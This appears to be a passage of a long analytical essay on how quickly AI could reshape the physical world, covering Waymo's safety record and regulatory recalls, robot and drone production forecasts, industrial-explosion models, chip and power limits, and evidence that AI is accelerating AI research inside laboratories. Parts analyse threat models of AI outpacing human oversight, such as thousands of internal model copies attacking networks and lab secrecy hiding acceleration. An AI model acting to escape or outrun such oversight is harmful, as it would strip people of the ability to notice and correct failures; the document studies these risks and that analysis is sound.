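| Waymo in California | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.22 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 28.1 million | 33.3 million |
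| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Collisions | 291 | 201 |
| Collisions per million miles | 10.3 | 6.0 |

The increase in empty miles suggests that Waymo's fleet grew faster than demand, though Hubbard also suggests that Waymo may have been preparing for new areas or still recovering from its pause in freeway driving between May and July. The remote assistance figure means that a car stopped and got help from Waymo's staff about once every 200 miles, so "driverless" cars still depend on people, and the amount of help grew with the number of miles. The fall in collisions is encouraging, and the empty miles don't fully explain it, because collisions per ride also fell by about 29%.

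Waymo's fleet is still tiny. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates for September of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix, 300 in Austin and smaller numbers elsewhere. The total is between 3,500 and 4,000 cars, or roughly one in 75,000 light vehicles on US roads. By November the service covered 15 cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

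Waymo's share of ride-hailing is larger but still small. Lyft gave about 828 million rides in 2024, or 16 million a week, and Lyft is much smaller than Uber. Waymo's half a million weekly rides are therefore probably less than 1% of the US total. Its local share can be much higher. The data company YipitData estimated that Waymo had about a quarter of the market within its San Francisco service area by spring 2025.

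Chinese companies have reached a similar scale. Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides in a single week in October 2025, the same number Waymo had reported that April. Pony.ai and WeRide each had roughly 1,000 robotaxis around the end of 2025. American regulation alone is unlikely to explain the slow start, since companies under a very different government took about as long.

Tesla remains well behind Waymo in fully driverless service. In January 2026 it began offering some rides in Austin without an employee in the car, but its California service uses human drivers. The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* quotes a CPUC official who said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state. Tesla holds the same kind of permit as a limousine company, so it doesn't have to file the safety reports that Waymo files.

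Larger fleets also need more space for parking, charging and cleaning. Lyft, which looks after Waymo's cars in Nashville, opened an 80,000-square-foot depot there in October. Sriram's *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* reports that Lyft's chief financial officer nevertheless expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale. He blamed hardware, regulation, operations and a public backlash against AI over data centres and jobs.

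### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars are much safer than the average human driver on the roads they use. The most useful peer-reviewed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., Traffic Injury Prevention, 2025). It compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting the human rates for the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, although the margin of error was wide because such crashes are rare. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

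Waymo employees wrote the study, which is a reason for some caution, but companies have to report crashes of driverless cars to the federal government, so outsiders can check much of the data. A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Waymo was involved in this study too, but insurance claims don't depend on the company's own judgement of what counts as a crash.

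Neither study had enough miles to compare deaths, and both cover a period before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public. Waymo has since claimed 92% fewer serious-injury crashes over 170 million miles. The Verge Today reports that figure along with a complaint about what such statistics omit. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Because there was no collision, the delay would not normally appear in the federal crash data.

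A low average crash rate can also hide a recurring dangerous behavior. California ordered Waymo's cars off the freeways in the same November that the Los Angeles Times reported the company's crash rate had fallen every year since 2023.

### How regulators stopped Cruise and Waymo

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, about three weeks after a single crash. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days after the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

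This correction was quick, but it almost failed at the first step, which was for regulators to find out what had happened. The DMV said that Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed that account. If the DMV was right, regulators depended on a second source even though the crash happened on a city street in front of witnesses and cameras.

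Waymo took longer to deal with its freeway problems. In mid-April 2026 its cars missed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and entered construction zones six times, according to Libertatea's *Waymo cheamă în service 4.000 de robotaxi-uri din cauza problemelor pe autostradă*. The company restricted freeway driving in Phoenix but continued it elsewhere. On 18 May seven of its cars made similar mistakes in the San Francisco Bay Area. One passenger posted a video and wrote that his car had driven through cones at highway speed while police chased it. Waymo stopped all freeway rides the next day.

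Waymo decided on 8 June to recall its fleet (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*), which for Waymo means correcting the software. Freeway rides returned gradually from the end of July, but the cars then began making mistakes around construction zones again. In November, California's regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo also paused freeway rides in the rest of the country. *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the cars had trouble with emergency vehicles too.

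Waymo contained the fault about five weeks after the Phoenix incidents and within a day of the Bay Area ones, but still hadn't fixed it after seven months. Keeping the cars off the freeway made this delay tolerable, because they couldn't hurt anyone there. The early warning was also less useful than it could have been, since the Phoenix failures didn't prevent the same kind of failure in California a month later.

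Waymo's attempt to keep its cars out of floodwater went much the same way. On 20 April an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road. The company changed the operating limits of every affected car that day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. A month later its cars got into floodwater in Atlanta, and it suspended service there. Incidents of illegal driving around school buses also continued after a recall in December 2025. So in three cases the first remedy wasn't enough. Anyone who counts on people to correct AI failures in time should probably allow for several attempts.

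In the flooding case, regulators estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the defect. This is normal for software, because cars running the same software share the same flaws, while human drivers make different mistakes. Sharing software also allows a company to change all the cars in a day.

It also means one event can affect many cars at once. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo had 829 vehicles in the affected area. Many of them stopped and blocked traffic while waiting for confirmation from remote staff, who couldn't keep up with the requests. Stopping is usually safe when one car can't determine how to proceed, but it works less well when hundreds stop together.

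### Would a better learner have been faster?

The main objection to using driverless cars as a guide to AI in general is that they learned very inefficiently. California requires teenagers to have 50 hours of supervised practice before the driving test, which is about 1,500 miles at 30 miles per hour. Google's cars had driven more than 800 times as far by 2015 and still weren't ready. If most of the delay came from the learning methods of the time, an AI system that learned as quickly as a person might have mastered driving in a few weeks.

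A teenager who starts driving at sixteen has already spent years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. This only partly helps the case for slow progress, because today's large AI models also learn a great deal about the world before anyone trains them for a particular job. A future model might need little extra practice to drive.

I think the better reply is about evidence. The RAND formula has no term for how fast the driver learned.

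Even if a driverless car learned to drive in an afternoon, it would still need to go 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as a human driver. We let teenagers drive after a short test because a century of experience with human drivers has taught us how risky new ones are, but nobody has that experience with a new kind of driver.

A large fleet, however, could collect the evidence quickly. If 100,000 cars each drove 300 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over nine days. But someone would first have to put 100,000 unproven cars on the road. The time needed to collect the evidence therefore depends partly on how much risk people will accept before they have it, and a company or government in a hurry might accept a lot.

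In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that regulation could slow the spread of AI considerably, but points out that it delayed even Waymo by only about five years. He also expects AI to be used first in jobs that need no government approval, and its record there to win it approval for others.

He doesn't explain how he gets five years, but it is about the time between California's first pilot programmes in 2018 and its full approval in August 2023. Arizona is a rough comparison. It required much less, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix almost three years before California's approval. So regulation probably delayed the San Francisco service by a few years. But the Phoenix service still opened sixteen years after the first desert race, which suggests that most of the delay came from the technology and the difficulty of making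 it safe. Better AI might greatly shorten that part of the delay.

### What carries over to other AI

Driverless cars support the claim that people are slow to hand over dangerous physical tasks to AI, even when a company has billions of dollars and a product that passengers like. The same will probably be true of surgical robots and of AI that controls chemical plants or aircraft, because failures there also do obvious damage and someone is held responsible.

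It is less clear that other kinds of AI will get the same treatment. A car crash happens at a particular place and time, usually with cameras running, and investigators can normally tell which car was involved. If a chatbot gave slightly bad medical advice to a million people, some of them might be harmed, but they would have no easy way to discover that the harm had a common cause.

Regulators could stop Cruise because it needed a permit and kept its cars in known depots. An AI laboratory generally needs no such permit to use a new model for its own research. Even with cars, oversight depends on how the law classifies a service, as Tesla's limousine permit shows. Public information is also limited, since California's published reports are heavily redacted because the companies claim confidentiality, as Abdelhalim (2026) notes in *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles*.

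Gradual expansion also worked because each failure was small enough to learn from, as when Waymo learned about construction zones from 13 incidents. That method can't measure the risk of an event that people would not survive. By the RAND formula, people would have to run a system for about 3,000 years without such an event to be 95% confident that its chance of causing one is below one in a thousand per year. Running 3,000 copies for one year would give the same confidence only if the copies failed independently, and copies of the same software often don't.

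## How fast robots, factories and power supply could grow

Waymo expanded slowly partly because it had to win the trust of regulators. Even if trust were no obstacle, and an AI system could do any manual job as soon as it had a suitable robot body, there would still be very few suitable bodies. An AI system, or a government that used one, would need a great many machines before it could do without human workers and soldiers, and building them could cause an important delay.

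### What AI could speed up

A new robot factory needs a site, permits, a power connection, machine tools, materials, parts from many suppliers and people who know how to run it. AI could probably make the planning much faster. It could design the production line, find suppliers, write the permit application overnight and guide an inexperienced worker through installing a machine.

Advanced AI could do much less about physical or legal delays. Concrete has to harden, and ships take weeks to cross the Pacific. Testing whether a robot's knee survives 5,000 hours of walking takes about seven months, unless engineers find a reliable way to shorten the test. If the law gives the public 60 days to comment on a new factory, even a perfect application has to wait that long. A government can waive the comment period, but skipping the knee test would mean more knees break in use.

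### Robot production today

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated for Epoch AI how many robots of five kinds the world made in 2025, and how quickly output had been doubling since 2022:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
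| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid figure seems about right. Unitree and AgiBot, both Chinese, each sold more than 5,000 robots that year, according to the website Vision of Humanity, and Chinese firms had close to 90% of the market. But the six-month doubling time is a weak guide to future growth. Denain and Rivière point out that doubling from a few hundred is easier than doubling from half a million, and that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work.

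Industrial robots are already useful, but their sales have barely grown since 2021, staying at roughly 500,000 a year according to the consultancy Deloitte. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, counted about 542,000 installations in 2024. China installed 295,000 of them, more than the rest of the world combined, according to federation figures in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Here's how robots and AI are already reshaping the Chinese economy*.

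### From 16,000 a year to 100 million robots

If factories make r robots a year and output doubles every T years, the total they have built after t years is:

total = r × (T / ln 2) × (2^(t/T) - 1)

The table shows how long it would take to build 100 million robots, ignoring any that wear out. One column starts from the 2025 output of humanoids and the other from the much larger output of robotic arms.

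| Doubling time | Starting from 16,000 a year | Starting from 570,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.5 years | 4.0 years |
| 1 year | 12.1 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 years | 22.2 years | 11.9 years |

Counted from mid-2025, the times in the humanoid column end in early 2032, 2037 and 2047. A hundred million robots would be about one for every 35 workers worldwide, though a robot that works day and night might replace three or four people.

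The growth rate matters more than the starting point, but the shape of the curve matters more than either. With a one-year doubling time, factories would have built only about 1.5 million humanoids after six of the twelve years and would build about half of the 100 million in the final year, so someone watching robot numbers for signs of danger would see little for a long time.

### Factories and gearboxes

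Denain and Rivière also asked what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Money would be no problem, but companies would need factories to make the robots. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think a new plant in China could take six to nine. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although a company can refit an existing car plant in six to ten months.

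Mass-producing humanoid robots would take surprisingly few workers. One estimate is that making ten million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, about 40,000 construction workers to build them, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

Parts are a tighter limit, especially precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, one of the main types, and the world makes about three million a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, there would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the 2025 level. More dexterous hands would need many more small reducers. But making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms or nanometre precision needed for computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think that very strong demand could raise production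 10 to 30 times by 2030.

They conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Growing from the 2025 base to between 1.5 and 10 million a year implies a doubling time of seven to ten months. If the demand appears, a doubling time of six months therefore looks too fast and two years too slow.

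Drone production could grow faster. Ukraine began making small attack drones in workshops rather than purpose-built factories, and production passed two million a year. Denain and Rivière think 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable by the end of 2030. For military force, that number probably matters more than the number of humanoid robots.

These estimates assume that ordinary people manage the expansion and that robots don't help build other robots. The argument for much faster growth makes neither assumption.

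### The case for an industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and a fully automated system of factories could build a copy of itself about once a year. Eventually, machines that assemble products atom by atom might copy themselves in days or weeks. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits natural resources impose.

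The tenfold estimate is bold, given that US aircraft production grew only about fivefold during the war, even with the support of the rest of the economy.

*AI 2027* describes a similar scenario, in which the US and China create special economic zones in 2028, waive bureaucratic rules there and let a superintelligent system plan production. The system instructs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Companies convert existing factories to make robots, and the robots help build better factories. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. The AI Futures Project estimates that the zones would double their output in about a year if they had to supply everything themselves, and faster if they could trade with the ordinary economy.

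A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids even two years after that. The scenario includes other types of robot, which makes the number easier to reach, but superintelligent management has to account for most of the difference. One of the AI Futures Project's reference points for the doubling time is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison is loose because a car is much easier to make than the presses, robot arms and chips that a new car factory needs.

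The growth calculation in Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, has a better foundation. Damon Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and what equipment each industry holds. A simple version of the calculation is:

x = Ax + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. A gives what each industry uses up per unit of output, including replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment it needs for each extra unit of output. Everything the economy makes goes either into current production or into new capacity, and g is the rate at which all the industries can grow together. Robots and computer chips replace workers, so A and B include them as two more products.

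Binder found that such an economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and because extra factories are of little use without extra workers.

The first few years would be slower, because the world has few autonomous robots and limited tools for making them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot output rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

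Binder assumes no new science and no superintelligence, which makes his result more convincing than a scenario in which a superintelligent system removes each obstacle. But he assumes that AI can do all the work, including operating robots as skillfully as people operate machines. He argues that an AI capable of every remote job would have these skills, and that people have done delicate work through remote-controlled arms for decades. He also says current systems are not close to that level.

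### Weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are doubtful about rapid growth even if AI becomes extremely good at many tasks. A restaurant with infinitely fast waiters can serve only as many meals as its kitchen cooks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links, and calculate how much the economy would gain if AI performed some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed:

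new output / old output = (1 / (1 - s))^(σ / (1 - σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of the economy, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below one, even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main estimate of σ.

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, assuming it makes up a third of GDP, would raise GDP by only 18%. That result depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks: the gain is 50% if σ is 0.5, and output more than triples if σ is 0.75.

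Suppose AI and robots do 95% of tasks with infinite productivity and only people can do the other 5%. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives an economy about 3.6 times as large. Binder considers almost the same case and says production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. The results differ mostly because Binder moves everyone whose job disappears into the remaining tasks, whereas the formula holds the output of those tasks fixed.

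AI could quickly teach a former accountant to fit a cable in a robot factory, but it would have trouble turning millions of accountants into qualified electricians in a year. Extra workers also don't help if the remaining task is a regulator's decision.

Jones and Tonetti also modelled growth over time, with automation itself speeding up research. If AI continues historical patterns, US growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this faster scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but it does mean very fast growth. The paper is preliminary, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) quotes a fastest case of 13% by 2040. Bayesian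 Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

Weak links can also make growth arrive late and all at once. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts slow automation of tasks among the more compelling objections to explosive growth, but still considers it unlikely to prevent such growth. If tasks depend strongly on one another, automating the early ones achieves little until the last few are automated too, which removes the final bottlenecks. Decades of modest growth would therefore be weak evidence against a later surge.

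GDP is probably the wrong measure for assessing existential risk. Binder forecasts physical output instead, because goods that machines make in huge quantities become cheap and may hardly raise GDP. A country could have a hundred times as many drones while childcare stayed expensive and GDP grew at an ordinary rate.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) uses Jones's work on weak links to argue that the economic effects of AI will come slowly, but Jones doesn't treat weak links as a safety argument. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that they may speed up the risks even while they delay the benefits, since breaking one link can disable the whole chain. His examples are AI-assisted attacks on the financial system or a virology lab.

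### Regulation and supply chains

Governments could refuse to allow robot factories, or could approve them as slowly as California approved robotaxis. Binder accepts that regulation would slow construction but doubts that it could stop it, because the factories would move to whichever state or country allowed them, and its neighbours would see it grow rich and well armed. This is plausible for a technology that any country can obtain, but less so while the supply chain depends on a few places. China makes most humanoids, but its industry relies on Nvidia's chips and software, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*. For now, the US and China could therefore each obstruct the other.

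Binder also dismisses slow diffusion as a delay of a few years, which he calls a rounding error when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That seems fair for a forecast of the century's economic growth, but a few extra years between the arrival of human-level AI and the arrival of its robots could matter a great deal for safety.

The number of those years people would get is very uncertain. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra thinks that AI able to run factories, mines and chip plants without human help is nearly imminent, while Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never exist.

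### Power and chips for AI itself

AI development also depends on physical construction, even before AI controls any robots. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as the time it takes to build a factory. If both are severe, AI can't improve much until new chip factories are built, and the whole process takes decades.

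Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, according to the International Energy Agency, which expected the figure to more than double by 2030. The main difficulty is getting hundreds of megawatts to one site, rather than the total. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical US power project completed in 2023 was finished almost five years after its developer requested a grid connection, compared with under two years in 2008.

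A company in a hurry can avoid some of the usual delays. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days, and ran portable gas turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power.

The supply of memory chips is harder to expand quickly. AI processors need a fast type of memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large volumes. In October 2025 SK Hynix said customers had already claimed all the memory it would make in 2026. Micron broke ground on a new plant in Idaho in September 2022 and, as of December 2025, expected the first output in mid-2027.

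These shortages would delay the first dangerous system if it needed a much larger data centre than anyone has, but less so if better algorithms could replace additional chips. Alexander attributes about half of the growth in AI's effective computing power since 2020 to better algorithms. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* judges from past research that there is a good chance that doubling the research effort, with the number of chips fixed, would at least double the quality of the algorithms, though it might not. If it did, AI researchers could keep improving AI for some time without new hardware.

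Experiments would still require chips. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because they run short of computing power.

A developer that trained a dangerous system would already have enough chips to run many copies of it. By a standard rule of thumb, training a model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), and generating a token takes about two per parameter. A data centre that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore generate up to 45 trillion in the next 100 days. That is about five million a second, enough for 50,000 copies to write 100 tokens a second each. The real number might be several thousand, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does and depends more on fast memory.

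A shortage of power or memory could keep the number of AI copies low for years. Several thousand copies, or even 50,000, could not take over the world's jobs, but they might be more than enough to attack computer networks or do AI research. The laboratory would also control access to its chips, so it could keep its own copies running and make customers wait.

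## Whether AI capability grows faster than society can absorb it

Thousands of copies of a model inside one laboratory are a bigger concern if the model is far more capable than any the public has used. Such a gap could develop if AI capability grows much faster than AI spreads through society. Some evidence suggests that capability might grow that fast, although it has become hard to measure.

### METR's time horizon

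The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

To find the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. One way to write it is:

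chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, meaning the value of t at which its chance of success is one half, and b sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for 80% success is h divided by 4^(1/b). If h is 12 hours and b is 0.7, for example, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 40 minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

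The doubling time depends on which years you include. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks and got 89 days for the period since 2024, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Several later estimates are close to four months. The differences matter a great deal if the trend continues, as the table shows for a model that starts with a 12-hour horizon:

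| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 3 working weeks |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 19 working weeks |
| 89 days | about 290-fold | 88 working weeks |

The measurements became unreliable for the most capable models. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Lee points out that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of four months, the two ends of that interval are about 15 months of progress apart. METR could say only that the next record holder, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

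Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was within the 2 to 30 minute range, so the later rise to 12 hours is more impressive than it looks on METR's chart.

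Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, none involves other people or AI agents, and few penalize mistakes or require the model to conserve a scarce resource. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that succeeding half the time is not evidence of reliable performance. Unreliability is a serious problem for an employer, but less of one for a researcher who can run an agent ten times and keep the best result.

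*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker where success required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

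### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 160 doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 80.

The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that growth sped up by about 90% in April 2024, to roughly 15 points a year, and it has been fairly steady since. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so laboratories can train models by trial and error. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

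Both measures show rapid growth, but neither shows that AI has started to accelerate its own development. Evidence of that has to come from inside the AI laboratories.

### When a laboratory is its own first customer

The central objection to the safety argument is that a laboratory can adopt its own models at once, as the AI Futures Project points out. If those models sped up AI research enough, recursive self-improvement could greatly increase capability before hospitals or ministries had started to adopt the model that began the process.

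AI laboratories already use models that nobody else has. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and its staff were using its best internal model before customers could. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates, so they deserve some caution.

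METR, an outside group, examined the same question. It had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives as its main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

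METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Its researchers thought AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). If so, AI alone had raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times its previous level.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but the two figures may be consistent. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the whole would go only 2.2 times as fast until AI could also do some of the remaining work.

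METR listed several reasons for doubt. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying they kept competitors from learning how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

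The secrecy matters to the safety argument because people have to notice a problem before they can correct it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The steadier acceleration appears only when the unreleased models are included.

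OpenAI has published more detail about its own research. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI says people remain central to the work. Even so, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices customers pay, and researchers said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months.

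### Is the feedback loop self-sustaining?

AI that speeds up AI research will cause an intelligence explosion only if each improvement speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

Suppose that doubling the quality of AI algorithms takes 12 months the first time. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years instead of the ten years they would take at a constant pace, and the last takes less than two months. If each doubling takes 20% longer because the easy ideas are used up, ten doublings take 26 years. Either case is possible even if AI does most of the research.

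Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration, according to the system card, or safety report, it published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the card, and METR's later estimate of 1.9 used newer models. The card's finding may have gone out of date within two months. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion is easier to reconcile with METR's estimate, because AI could double the pace of research once without making each further gain come sooner.

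The threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has, and adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, so we can't conclude from it with confidence that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. One doubling of the pace is also very little evidence for predicting that the acceleration will compound.

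METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Limits on power and chips, which slow data centre construction, could still matter, especially if research needs large experiments.

Direct tests of AI research show more modest results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already very fast entry. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and hiring a person was cheaper than using AI for budgets above a threshold of at most $3,300.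 Newer models might do better, but these results don't suggest that AI is about to run a laboratory.

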